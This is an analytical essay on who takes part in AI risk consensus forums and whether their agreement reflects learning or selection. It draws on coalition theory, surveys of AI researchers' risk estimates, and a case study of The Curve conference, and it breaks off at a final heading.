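# Who Takes Part in AI Risk Consensus Forums, and What Their Agreement Shows

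## Coalitions, expert forums and the conditions for learning

Consensus forums on AI risk are meetings, panels and event series whose participants try to reach a shared statement, report or understanding of the dangers of artificial intelligence. Their hosts include governments, universities, companies and non-profit organisations. Participants may include computer scientists, civil servants, lawyers, philosophers and critics of the companies that build AI. Organisers often present these forums as places where opposing camps meet and learn from one another. A joint statement at the end may show that they did, but it may also mean that one of the camps did not attend.

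A small example is the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Triad*, an hour-long panel at Harvard University on 5 November 2025. The speakers were Jason Crawford, who founded an institute that promotes technological progress; Amba Kak, who co-leads AI Now, which works on AI and concentrated power; and Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns against national security risks from advanced AI. The organisers complained that such camps too often speak past one another. They advertised a conversation and did not promise a joint statement. If the speakers had produced one, readers might not have been able to tell whether one speaker had persuaded the other two or all three had already agreed with it before the panel. A statement would have been much easier to write if two of McGrail's colleagues had taken the places of Crawford and Kak, and a reader who saw only the text might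 not have noticed the difference.

### Coalitions and what their members believe

Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith created the advocacy coalition framework in the 1980s to explain how policy changes, over a decade or more, in disputes where people want different things and also disagree about technical facts. Its main actors are coalitions, groups of people from different organisations who share basic policy beliefs on an issue and coordinate to some degree. Weible and Nohrstedt, in *The advocacy coalition framework*, require both the shared beliefs and the coordination, so two professors who hold the same opinion but never act on it together are not a coalition. The coordination can be as loose as exchanging information or adjusting one's plans to suit an ally's.

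The framework sorts beliefs by how hard they are to shift. The hardest to shift are general convictions about liberty, equality, markets and the state, which people mostly acquire in childhood. Policy core beliefs come next. These are basic beliefs about a policy area, such as how serious a problem is and who should deal with it. Secondary beliefs are narrower and concern a particular cause, measure or instrument. Sabatier (2007), in *Theories of the Policy Process*, gives the example of Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada, where one side wanted to develop land and the other wanted to preserve it. Their policy core beliefs conflicted, but both sides might still agree to restrict building on steep slopes where erosion is severe, because such a rule involves only secondary beliefs. In AI policy, the belief that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and governments must guard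 against it is a policy core belief, while a belief about how soon a developer must report a security incident is secondary.

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected people to give up secondary beliefs before admitting a weakness in their policy core, and expected the line-up of allies and opponents to remain stable for a decade or so. One reason is that people filter new information through their existing beliefs. Another is the "devil shift", the tendency to see opponents as more powerful and more wicked than they are, which drives people towards their allies and makes them less willing to deal with the other side.

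Learning here means a lasting change of belief caused by evidence, argument or experience. It differs from a change in who is counted. If the doubters leave a meeting, the average level of worry in the room rises, though nobody has learned anything. Learning also differs from convergence. Weible and Nohrstedt count a better grasp of strategy as learning, so a coalition can learn a lot about how to beat its opponents without coming any closer to agreeing with them.

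Most learning happens among allies. In *Expert-Based Information and Policy Subsystems*, Weible (2008) compared three ideal types of policy area. Where a single coalition dominates, he expected much learning inside it, largely reinforcing what members already thought, and none across coalitions, since the opposition is disorganised or absent. Where hostile coalitions compete, he expected a little learning across them. He expected a lot of learning in both directions only where coalitions still disagree but have enough common ground to negotiate.

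The same contrast applies to a single meeting. In a within-coalition forum, nearly all participants belong to one coalition, whatever their countries, employers or disciplines. In a cross-coalition forum, members of at least two opposed coalitions take a substantial part. People can learn useful things in either, but only a cross-coalition forum can show whether opponents learn from each other.

### The forum hypothesis

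Weible and Nohrstedt restate Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith's idea that learning between coalitions is most likely where there is a forum "prestigious enough to force professionals from different coalitions to participate" and "dominated by professional norms". Sabatier lists the same two conditions among the framework's hypotheses.

The word "force" in the hypothesis implies that opponents would rather not come and that prestige overcomes their reluctance. The hypothesis makes predictions about learning only when opponents take part, so a forum they skipped is neither a success nor a failure for it. Anyone who cites this theory in favour of a particular AI dialogue therefore has to show first that the opponents attended. An impressive host is weak evidence of that, because prestige depends on the audience. A gathering that safety researchers feel they must attend may have no prestige for the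 founder of a start-up.

Later work on the framework added that a "hurting stalemate", as well as prestige, can bring adversaries together. In such a stalemate, every side finds the status quo unacceptable and has no better venue in which to change it. *Using the Advocacy Coalition Framework to Understand Collaborative Policy Processes* (Koebele 2016), which draws on interviews with 28 participants in a Colorado water process, treats this as the usual origin of collaboration between coalitions. Sabatier advised that negotiating with people who like things as they are is probably a waste of time, since they have little reason to concede anything. Someone who is content with the present speed of AI development, and who can lobby a legislature directly, is not in a hurting stalemate. Attendance does not guarantee movement either, since Koebele notes that some groups stay adversarial even in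 a largely collaborative process.

Shared professional norms help people learn from one another, because people with the same training accept the same methods and kinds of evidence. But Weible also expected coalitions to listen most to experts whose approach supports what the coalition already believes, so discipline and coalition partly overlap. An organiser who picks participants with compatible training, hoping for a productive discussion, may therefore pick only one side. This is a real risk in AI, where the people who worry about loss of control and the people who study algorithmic discrimination come largely from different academic traditions. It is not obvious whose professional norms should govern a forum that includes both groups.

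Under other hypotheses in the framework, learning across coalitions should be likeliest when conflict is high enough to hold rivals' attention but low enough that they do not become entrenched. Both sides need the technical resources to argue, and the dispute should involve secondary beliefs on at least one side, so learning is unlikely when two policy cores conflict directly. Learning is also more likely when there are accepted data and theory, and when the system being studied, such as a river, does not itself act strategically. A debate about whether AI will escape human control meets almost none of these conditions. The participants have no agreed data on such an event, the claim belongs to the policy core of those who make it, and they disagree about whether the machines would act strategically. Learning seems more likely on a narrower question, such as how to test a model for a particular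 dangerous ability.

Weible and Nohrstedt describe the findings on professional forums as mixed, drawing on a 2009 review by Weible, Sabatier and Kelly McQueen. A study of Danish pharmacy policy by Jakob Bjerg Larsen and colleagues found learning between coalitions on policy core beliefs as well as secondary ones, which is more than the theory allows. This suggests that opponents can sometimes persuade each other on fundamentals. Researchers also developed the framework by studying American energy and environmental disputes, many of them between coalitions that had fought for decades. AI risk is a much younger field of policy, and its coalitions may be less stable. The forum hypothesis is best treated as a reasonable guess about which conditions favour learning, and the existence of a forum is not evidence that learning took place.

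### Four camps, and people outside them

The public debate over AI risk has more than the two sides it is often reduced to. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, and another group of researchers who also work on the harms of AI attacked it for dwelling on speculative dangers. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes the stereotypes of these two sides and then debunks them. Dividing the debate into four camps is still a simplification, but it is more useful than dividing it into two.

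The concerned think catastrophe from advanced AI is a serious possibility that should shape policy now. They expect that if development continues, someone will eventually build autonomous systems that people cannot control, and they point out that nobody has a reliable way to give such systems goals compatible with human ones. Because a catastrophe could harm everyone, including future generations, they want precautions before the risk is proven.

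AI ethics scholars prioritise present harms, discrimination, labour and corporate power. They hold that developers have real control over what they build and should be accountable for it, above all to the people who already bear most of the harm. Some also worry about catastrophe, though many think losing control to a machine is too unlikely to deserve its place on the agenda.

Accelerationists hold that faster AI development is good and that most proposed restraints do harm. They believe AI could improve billions of lives through scientific discovery and economic growth. They argue that delay also harms people, such as patients who die before a treatment arrives.

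Industry sceptics build or sell AI and doubt that it poses a catastrophic risk. They would say their doubt comes from daily work with the systems, which they regard as tools whose faults engineers can find and fix. Many also fear that rules written for hypothetical disasters would burden small firms and open-source developers, while the largest companies could absorb the cost of complying.

Organisers use labels differently, which can mislead. The Berkman Klein Center's "skeptics" distrust both salvation and doomsday stories and study how AI deepens inequality, so they are close to the AI ethics scholars described here. The Center's panel therefore drew on three of the four camps and had no speaker from the industry sceptics.

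Many people fit none of these descriptions, or several. A researcher can fear both extinction and biased hiring software, and an accelerationist can want strict rules on biological weapons. Bristow and colleagues list security professionals, regulators, open-source developers, investors and people in the majority world among the groups that a two-sided picture leaves out, and observe that political and demographic loyalties cut across all these divisions. Belonging to a camp is also not enough to make someone a member of a coalition, because that takes coordination.

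A joint text does not show that its signatories learned anything if they already agreed on its content. Bristow and colleagues find that the ethics and alignment communities, despite their hostility, already support many of the same policy proposals. If members of both sign a call for outside audits of AI companies, the forum is cross-coalition and the agreement is real, but there may have been no learning, since each side could have signed the same text a year earlier for its own reasons.

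### Five steps from a field to a list of signatures

Between everyone who might have something to say about AI risk and the names under a statement, a group narrows five times:

1. The organisers consider some people and never think of others.
2. They invite some of those whom they considered.
3. Some of the invited accept.
4. Some of those who accept stay to the end.
5. Some of those who stay sign.

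The first two steps are invitation selection, in which organisers narrow the pool of participants through their choices of networks, criteria, seats and agenda. The remaining three are self-selection, in which invitees narrow it by choosing to accept, refuse, leave or withhold a signature. The two overlap slightly, because invitees may refuse over an agenda that treats catastrophe as a settled premise, which is the organisers' choice.

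Small differences at each step compound quickly. Suppose a field has 2,000 people, half of them concerned about catastrophe and half opposed to that view, and that each step keeps 60% of the remaining concerned and 40% of the remaining opponents. After five steps, about 78 of the concerned (1,000 × 0.6⁵) and 10 opponents (1,000 × 0.4⁵) are left. Nearly nine in ten signatures then come from one half of an evenly divided field, although nobody has changed their mind. Real proportions will differ from step to step, and an organiser can counter the effect by deliberately seeking out opponents. But effort at one step can't make up for losing every opponent at another. If a hundred accelerationists are invited and none accepts, none will sign.

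Sabatier's recommendations for negotiations between coalitions can be read as attempts to keep people from dropping out along this path. He wanted organisers to include every relevant group, even those with a reputation for being "difficult", and to take money from members of different coalitions. He also wanted a respected, neutral chair, and the same representatives at each of at least half a dozen meetings over a year or so, because turnover destroys trust. Weible's account of how participation shrinks is particularly relevant to the fourth step. People run out of time, the subject drops out of the news, and the regulars develop a vocabulary that puts newcomers off.

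For the last step, Sabatier favoured a consensus rule, which gives each party a veto. The veto protects only dissenters who are still present, and each dissenter who leaves before then makes unanimity easier to reach.

Outsiders usually know least about the most important of these steps. Organisers publish the signatures, sometimes the list of attendees, seldom the invitations, and almost never the names of people they didn't think to invite. Readers can't tell from the signatures how many coalitions were present, because signatories from a dozen countries and professions can all belong to the same one. Finding out takes other evidence, such as surveys of opinion or records of who writes papers with whom.

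## How to tell whether a forum crosses coalitions

Whether a forum is skewed depends on the population one compares it with. A room where 34 of 40 people are concerned about catastrophe is badly skewed if half of the relevant population is concerned, and a fair sample if 85% is. The right population depends on what the organisers claim:

- If they claim to report what experts think, the benchmark is all AI researchers.
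- If they claim that opponents found agreement, it is the coalitions active in AI policy.
- If they claim that their proposal can become law or company practice, it is the people able to block or carry out that decision.

A forum can represent one of these populations well and include no one from another. For example, forty machine learning researchers drawn at random would represent their field quite well but would probably include no legislators.

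### What AI researchers think

The best-known evidence on researchers comes from AI Impacts, a Berkeley organisation that has run four surveys since 2016. It fielded the latest in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading AI research venues. It received 2,052 answers, a response rate of 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

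The median respondent gave a 10% chance that future AI progress would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. When AI Impacts pooled three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. They disagreed about what to do. When asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one, and 34% a slower one.

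People in public debate often cite the 10% figure as the chance of human extinction alone, though the question also covered outcomes in which people survive without power. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against building superintelligent AI with present methods, describes the median view as roughly a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all".

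The share of researchers who count as "concerned" in these answers depends on the test. It is 51% if the test is a risk of at least 10%, 46% if it is substantial or extreme concern about a powerful AI with badly set goals, and 34% if it is wanting a slower pace. Portfolio also cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main worry in answer to an open question. These results are compatible, since a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about disinformation. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread. But a critic can cite the 3% to make concerned researchers look like a fringe, and an organiser can cite the 51% to make them look mainstream. A fair comparison requires the forum's participants to answer the same question as the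 surveyed researchers.

The survey with the 3% result is probably one by O'Donovan and colleagues (2025), because the size matches. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its own methods, that survey was 53% larger than AI Impacts' 2023 round of 2,778 people and had a 4% response rate. AI Impacts also objects that O'Donovan and colleagues were not transparent about their choice of population and excluded about 20% of completed answers. AI Impacts is defending its own work, but a 4% response rate is still a serious weakness.

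Other organisations use expert panels. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveys computer scientists, economists and technologists every month, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave even odds that by 2030 an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, said 2028, and the public said 2037. Portfolio reports that the panel's median expert still expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. A forum made up mostly of company leaders would therefore expect faster change than this panel.

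A panel of this kind needs members who will keep answering month after month, so a single response rate can't show who dropped out. The questions can also limit the answers. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a forum post, objects that one question made respondents choose among a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario for 2030. Anyone who expected a different outcome had no accurate answer to choose.

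*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a method in which chosen experts answer over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts from many countries rated 24 risks. They gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if business continued as usual. The study's definition of catastrophe includes a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, so these estimates are less alarming, compared with the AI Impacts result, than they sound. Even with practical countermeasures, five risks stayed above 10%, including environmental harm and inequality with unemployment. An AI ethics scholar could agree with all these ratings and still think that talk of extinction is a distraction.

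Small polls can illustrate opinion but make poor benchmarks. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, in which almost 40% wanted to slow the most advanced systems. Even if Cybernews had chosen the researchers at random, the margin of error would be more than nine percentage points either way.

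### The researchers who did not answer

Nine in ten of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited to its latest survey did not answer. This distorts the benchmark only if their views differ from those of the respondents, but a modest difference in response rates between camps is enough. Suppose that 15% of researchers who put the risk at 10% or more responded, compared with 7.5% of everyone else. The overall response rate would still be 10%, but the first group, which makes up 51% of respondents, would be only 34% of the field. If the two rates were swapped, it would be 68%. In general, the odds of a view among respondents equal its odds in the field multiplied by the response rate of those who hold it and divided by the response rate of those who don't.

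Researchers who are interested in AI risk may be more likely both to answer a long questionnaire and to accept an invitation to a dialogue. If so, the survey and the forum would both overrepresent them, and comparing the two would make the forum look more representative than it is.

A commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that many researchers are not worried about AI, may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies to this kind of criticism in the FAQ. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so hardly anyone quit on seeing the questions about extinction. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines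 gave a median answer of 5%, the same as respondents overall in 2023. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to fill in a questionnaire because they are passionate about it.

Grace concedes that safety researchers are probably more likely to take part and that a few people stay away because of their opinions. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) that most groups responded at similar rates in 2023, but women took part at about 66% of the base rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People whose first degree was from Asia took part at 84% of the base rate and gave higher estimates of risk, so their lower participation would reduce the survey's risk estimate. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) adds that authors with more than 1,000 citations, the senior people a prestigious forum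 would want, were 69% as likely to take part as the average.

These checks make it unlikely that enthusiasts produced the 5% median. They are less useful for detecting whether sceptical researchers recognised the organisation and deleted the email, because the test of people who had thought little about the subject compares respondents only with each other. The checks also come from 2023. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports a 17% response rate, which fell to 15% in the next round and 10% in the latest. The median risk doubled as the rate fell from 15% to 10%. Researchers may have become more worried, but part of the rise could come from a change in who answered.

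Some researchers were never invited to answer, so even a perfect response rate would not have included them. AI Impacts thinks its latest sample underweights staff at the leading AI companies because those companies now publish less at the six venues. The six also do not include FAccT or AIES, two specialist conferences where many AI ethics scholars publish.

### The coalitions active in policy

Members of a coalition must coordinate as well as share opinions, so a survey of individual opinions cannot identify coalitions. Co-authorship is one visible sign of coordination among researchers. Roytburg and Miller (2025) used it to measure the distance between AI safety and AI ethics in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*.

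They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, including the specialist ethics conferences, and kept the 11,831 that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. Many of these were irrelevant, so they had a language model read the titles and abstracts and decide which papers were mainly about safety or ethics. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. A paper counted as pure safety if all its matching keywords came from the safety list, pure ethics if all came from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. They classified each author in the same way, based on all of that author's papers. The author network included only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

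Their main measure is homophily, the share of co-author ties that join two people from the same community. It was 83.1%, compared with about half if the pure safety and pure ethics authors had paired up at random. The gap between the two fields is real, at least for people who publish in only one of them.

The finding that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one community probably does not describe the whole network. About 51% of authors with two or more papers are mixed, meaning they work in both safety and ethics, and the published numbers seem to leave them out or assign them to a side. Roytburg and Miller report homophily of 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. In a network with only those two groups, these percentages imply about 2.77 ties within safety and 2.14 within ethics for every tie between them. In-group ties would then make up 4.92 of every 5.92 ties, or 83.1%,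 which matches the published figure.

Their evidence that the connections between the fields are fragile is weaker. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, but the figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random over the same network. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network and would be there without any divide. They also found that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other through five or fewer co-author links, against 21.5% with random labels. Among pairs of ethics authors, the figure was only 15.0%, so two ethics scholars were slightly harder to connect than a safety researcher and an ethics scholar.

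The study's labels also limit its use for judging a forum. Roytburg and Miller count a method for making chatbots produce less harmful text as safety research, though its author may have no opinion about human extinction. Their data also contain no category for accelerationists or industry sceptics, who may express their views more through companies, investment and lobbying than through conference papers. An organiser who wants to represent the coalitions active in policy would also need to look at, for example, who testifies before legislatures, who responds to consultations and who signs letters together. Headcount would be a poor way to weight the resulting list of organisations and their allies, since a coalition of a dozen well-connected companies can matter more than one of a thousand academics.

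### The people who can block or carry out a decision

A few officials and executives can stop a proposal that every researcher supports. TVW reports that President Donald Trump has signed orders to limit regulation by the states. He has also chosen a voluntary arrangement over an industry-wide mandate. Under this arrangement, developers let American intelligence agencies examine advanced models before release. If a forum recommends mandatory testing in the United States, its chances depend more on his position than on the median answer of 1,580 researchers.

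No survey supplies this benchmark, because the relevant people change with the decision. A federal testing law needs Congress and the president, while a shared testing standard could begin with the handful of companies that build the most advanced models. Organisers can list the relevant people before sending invitations, then check how many attended or sent representatives. Attendance by powerful people is no evidence that opponents attended, since a minister who already fears catastrophe, for example, adds nothing to the forum's range of views.

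### Coding participants from what they said beforehand

To compare a forum with any of these populations, coders have to decide what each participant believed when they were invited. The safest evidence is what participants had already said in public, in papers, testimony, interviews and signed letters. Coders should exclude anything said after the invitation, because a statement made after the meeting may reflect its influence, and a coder who relied on it could mistake someone the meeting persuaded for someone who already agreed.

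Coders should record each person's answers to specific questions before assigning them to a camp straight away. Does the person think that an AI catastrophe is a serious possibility, that it should shape policy now, that present harms come first, or that most proposed restraints do more harm than good? Bristow and colleagues list many other points on which people within the familiar camps disagree, such as whether openly released models will pose a significant risk and whether companies profit from talk of extinction. Some people will belong to two camps, and coders should record both. They should mark people who have said nothing relevant as "unknown", even though an organiser may be tempted to count them as neutral.

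Optimists and pessimists about AI can hold compatible conclusions, so a pessimistic tone is not enough to identify an opponent. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to extract arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and two human coders checked the results for 30 speakers. The study then paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments to test whether one person could hold both conclusions. The conclusions conflicted in 82% of pairs on existential risk, 37% on jobs and 26% on human relationships. Sorting speakers into optimists and pessimists would therefore greatly overstate their disagreement about jobs.

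Koçak and colleagues also found that 76% of conclusions rested on at least one unstated premise, and that speakers left value judgements unstated more often than any other kind of premise. Coders therefore need to be careful when inferring a speaker's values. For example, Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, and Roman Yampolskiy, who believes that nobody can guarantee control of superintelligent AI, both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures.

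Two people should code each participant separately, ideally from a list that mixes attendees with non-attendees so that the coders cannot guess who attended. They should then publish how often they agreed, corrected for chance. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It is easy to report the uncorrected agreement rate as kappa by mistake. Roytburg and Miller report a kappa of 0.925 for their two annotators, who agreed on 111 of 120 papers, but 111 divided by 120 is 0.925, so their figure seems to be the uncorrected rate.

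All this is laborious, and organisers often point to the range of countries or employers instead. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* shows why employers are a poor guide to coalitions. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Thomas Larsen works at the AI Futures Project. A participant list with both would show two employers, but Larsen used to work at Soares's institute, and both describe ways AI could wipe out humanity. Heidy Khlaaf is a former safety engineer at OpenAI, so someone classifying participants by career might group her with them. But she is now chief AI scientist at AI Now, and in the same article she compares unfalsifiable claims of doom to religious arguments.

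A forum's mix of countries is also a poor guide to whether it crosses coalitions. When AI Impacts split its 2023 respondents by where they had studied, and by whether they worked in industry or universities, every group it checked had a median risk estimate of at least 5%. The large disagreements are between individuals inside those groups. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports a Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Three mathematics professors at one university in Gothenburg put the risk of human extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050 at between 60% and 80%. Others thought the risk was low, and some refused to give a number because too little is known. An organiser could invite people from five Nordic countries and get a panel that agrees or one that strongly disagrees, depending on whom they chose.

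### A room of forty people

Suppose coders classify the 40 participants in an invented forum. They code 34 as concerned, 4 as AI ethics scholars, and 2 as accelerationists or industry sceptics. For simplicity, each person has one code, and accelerationists and industry sceptics share a category.

One way to describe the room is to count the pairs of people from different camps. Forty people form 40 × 39 ÷ 2 = 780 pairs, of which 34 × 4 + 34 × 2 + 4 × 2 = 212, or 27%, cross camps. If the three camps had 14, 13 and 13 seats instead, 533 pairs would cross camps, or 68%, which is the most that three camps allow. Two participants talking at lunch would usually agree about the basic danger in the first room and usually disagree in the second. If the organisers divide the first room into five tables of eight, at least three tables will have no accelerationist or industry sceptic.

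The measure treats every difference between camps as equally large and does not account for who does the talking. It also depends on the number of categories, since an even split between two camps can reach only 51%. It is useful for comparing forums when coders have sorted their participants in the same way.

The pair count describes how mixed a room is. Whether the room is skewed still depends on the benchmark. If half of the relevant population were concerned and the organisers had drawn 40 names at random, a room with 34 or more of the concerned would turn up about four times in a million. Something other than luck filled the seats, but the participant list cannot show what. Two quite different histories produce exactly this room:

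| | Concerned | AI ethics scholars | Accelerationists or industry sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **History A:** invited | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Accepted | 68% | 16% | 8% |
| Attended | 34 | 4 | 2 |
| **History B:** invited | 40 | 5 | 3 |
| Accepted | 85% | 80% | 67% |
| Attended | 34 | 4 | 2 |

In history A the organisers sent half of their invitations to people outside the concerned camp, and most of those people refused. Sending more of the same invitations would achieve little until the organisers found out why. In history B most of the people they invited came, but only eight of those invited were from outside the concerned camp. Critics who accused the organisers of excluding opponents would be right only about B, and organisers who complained that opponents never come would be right only about A.

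The high acceptance rates in history B call for some caution. The 67% rate is only two people out of three, so one more refusal would have halved it. The organisers may also have invited opponents they already knew and expected to accept. If they had invited 25 ethics scholars and 25 accelerationists and industry sceptics, they might have received as many refusals as the organisers in history A.

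## Invitations through personal networks and shared premises

Organisers can end up with a list like the one in history B without deciding to exclude anyone. A private organiser has no official register of the people who matter in AI, so she starts with those she knows and asks them who else should come. She may also ask her funders. One forecasting study, for example, took referrals from staff at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. An application form lets strangers ask for a place, but many of them hear about the form from someone who has already attended, and the organiser still chooses among the applicants.

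Many organisers also want their guests to share some belief about AI, which some publish and others apply without noticing. Organisers who don't fear AI do this too. The Cerebral Valley AI Summit, a San Francisco event for founders and investors, is also invitation-only, with an application form. In Newcomer's *Dario Amodei, Ali Ghodsi & Nikesh Arora to Speak*, the hosts promise a crowd "who get what's going on in AI" and mention that earlier guests later raised nine-figure sums from contacts they made there.

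### How referrals reproduce the first group

In a hypothetical field, half the people are concerned about catastrophe and half aren't. An organiser's first 20 guests are people she knows, and 18 of them are concerned. She asks each guest to recommend two newcomers, and nine in ten recommendations are for someone who shares the guest's view. The 18 concerned guests supply 36 names, about 32 of them concerned. The other two guests supply 4 names, hardly any of them concerned. So about 33 of the 40 newcomers, or 82%, are concerned, compared with 50% of the field.

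If the organiser then asks only the newcomers for names, and repeats this, the concerned share falls slowly. If x is the concerned share of one batch, the share of the next is 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x), so each round cuts the distance from an even split by a fifth. After enough rounds, the makeup of a batch would barely depend on who was invited first. But a yearly conference may complete only one round a year, and the original guests tend to come back.

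Suppose the organiser also screens the people whom guests recommend. She accepts 80% of those who are concerned and 50% of the others, perhaps because fewer of the others hold the belief she is looking for.

| Share of each new batch who are concerned | First group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals only | 90% | 82% | 76% | 70% |
| Referrals and screening | 90% | 88% | 87% | 86% |

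With screening, the share never falls below about 85%, however long the referral chain gets. The same screen applied to names drawn at random from the field would give only 62%. Referrals and screening together have a much larger effect than either has alone, because referrals supply a pool that already favors one view and screening keeps the pool from returning to the field's usual mix.

The 90% figure is a guess, but it has some basis. Roytburg and Miller found that, among people who publish only in AI safety or only in AI ethics, about 83% of co-author ties were within the same field. Friends who recommend each other for a weekend away may well be more alike than co-authors.

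### The Curve

The Curve is a yearly weekend conference in Berkeley, California, about where AI is going and what to do about it, first held in November 2024. *Transformative AI discourse in >280 characters*, The Curve's page for sponsors, described plans for 150 people, the "vast majority" of them invited, and promised advocates of safety, slowing down, open source and progress. In the end, 220 people came. The Golden Gate Institute for AI, a think tank, now hosts the conference, and Manifund co-hosted it in 2025. In *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), a talk at that year's conference, Manifund's head described Manifund as a funding platform that mostly supports AI safety projects.

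The organisers of The Curve use all the methods described above. Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve 2025* (2025) invited applications and asked newsletter readers to recommend friends and colleagues. About 350 people attended that year. The organisers described the October 2026 event as invitation-only, but they again took applications and recommendations, and journalists had to apply like everyone else. Individual tickets cost $450 to $1,200, with discounts for people who couldn't afford them.

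The result is more varied than the invented example suggests. Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve* lists 88 speakers for 2026, twelve of whom work for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or OpenAI's foundation. The speakers also include Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who wants to slow AI down, and Matt Perault, head of AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. After the 2025 meeting, the writer Eli Pariser noted in *What I Saw Around The Curve* that the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen was among the backers of a $100 million campaign fund against AI regulation. Speakers from the labour movement include April Verrett, president of the service workers' union SEIU, and Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, which belongs to the main American union federation. The list also has members of Congress, a campaigner from a parents' group and Joe Allen, a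 populist writer who opposes merging people with machines.

Guests at The Curve disagree about policy, and some of them argue about it professionally. Anton Leicht writes in *A Coalition For The Future* that many guests in 2025 had been on opposite sides of SB 1047, a Californian bill on AI safety. The Curve is probably a cross-coalition forum on regulation, though a speaker list can't show how much each side participated.

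The organisers say that participants share "the expectation that AI will be a transformative technology", along with excellence in their field, active work on AI's direction and openness to learning from one another. People worried about AI and accelerationists both meet the first condition, since both expect enormous change, though they disagree about whether to hurry it. The condition excludes people who think AI won't matter very much, such as those who see it as an overpriced tool that will save companies some money and disappoint their investors. Many industry sceptics lean that way, and so do some AI ethics scholars, who regard talk of transformation as advertising.

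The journalist Casey Newton made nearly the same distinction after attending the first Curve. In Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, he divided AI's critics into those who think it is "fake and sucks" and those who think it is "real and dangerous", and associated the second group with people who work on AI or study it. The entry criterion admits the second group and would exclude the first if the organisers applied it strictly. Newton also found the conference a bit one-sided and couldn't recall hearing anyone argue that AI development should speed up. Accelerationists may have been there without Newton meeting them, since one guest hears only some of the sessions, but he was looking for that argument.

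Critics of the industry took offence, and Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences* replied that sceptics are "frequently excluded from the conversation" until the harm is obvious. This charge is only partly fair to The Curve. Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Past editions* lists among the guests of the first two years Gary Marcus, perhaps the best-known critic of language models, Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, and Timothy Lee, a journalist who doubts that superintelligence could simply take over the world. None of the three is among the 88 speakers for 2026, though the organisers promised more names. A few famous sceptics can provide a good debate, but they are far too few to change the overall view of several hundred guests.

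"Transformative" also covers a wide range of views. Someone who expects AI to matter as much as electricity could honestly claim to meet the criterion, and so could someone who expects it to cause human extinction. How many people the criterion excludes therefore depends on how the organisers interpret it and on how many people decide they don't meet it and never apply.

When a forum's guests already share a premise, their agreement can look like a discovery. In Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Reflections on The Curve* (2025), a collection of comments that the organisers requested from guests, Sabrina Ross of Meta writes that the gloomiest and the most hopeful observers of AI tend to reason from the "same set of facts". This is to be expected at The Curve, because the organisers look for people who accept the largest of those facts. Her observation may hold elsewhere too, but testing it would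 require a forum that selects its guests differently.

Other guests say they learned something new. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, says in the same collection that she heard dozens of concrete ideas about student privacy and AI safety that her union hadn't considered. This is better evidence of learning because it concerns measures she could adopt, rather than a premise she had to hold on arrival. But she was a satisfied guest, and the organisers chose to quote her.

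### The board of pins

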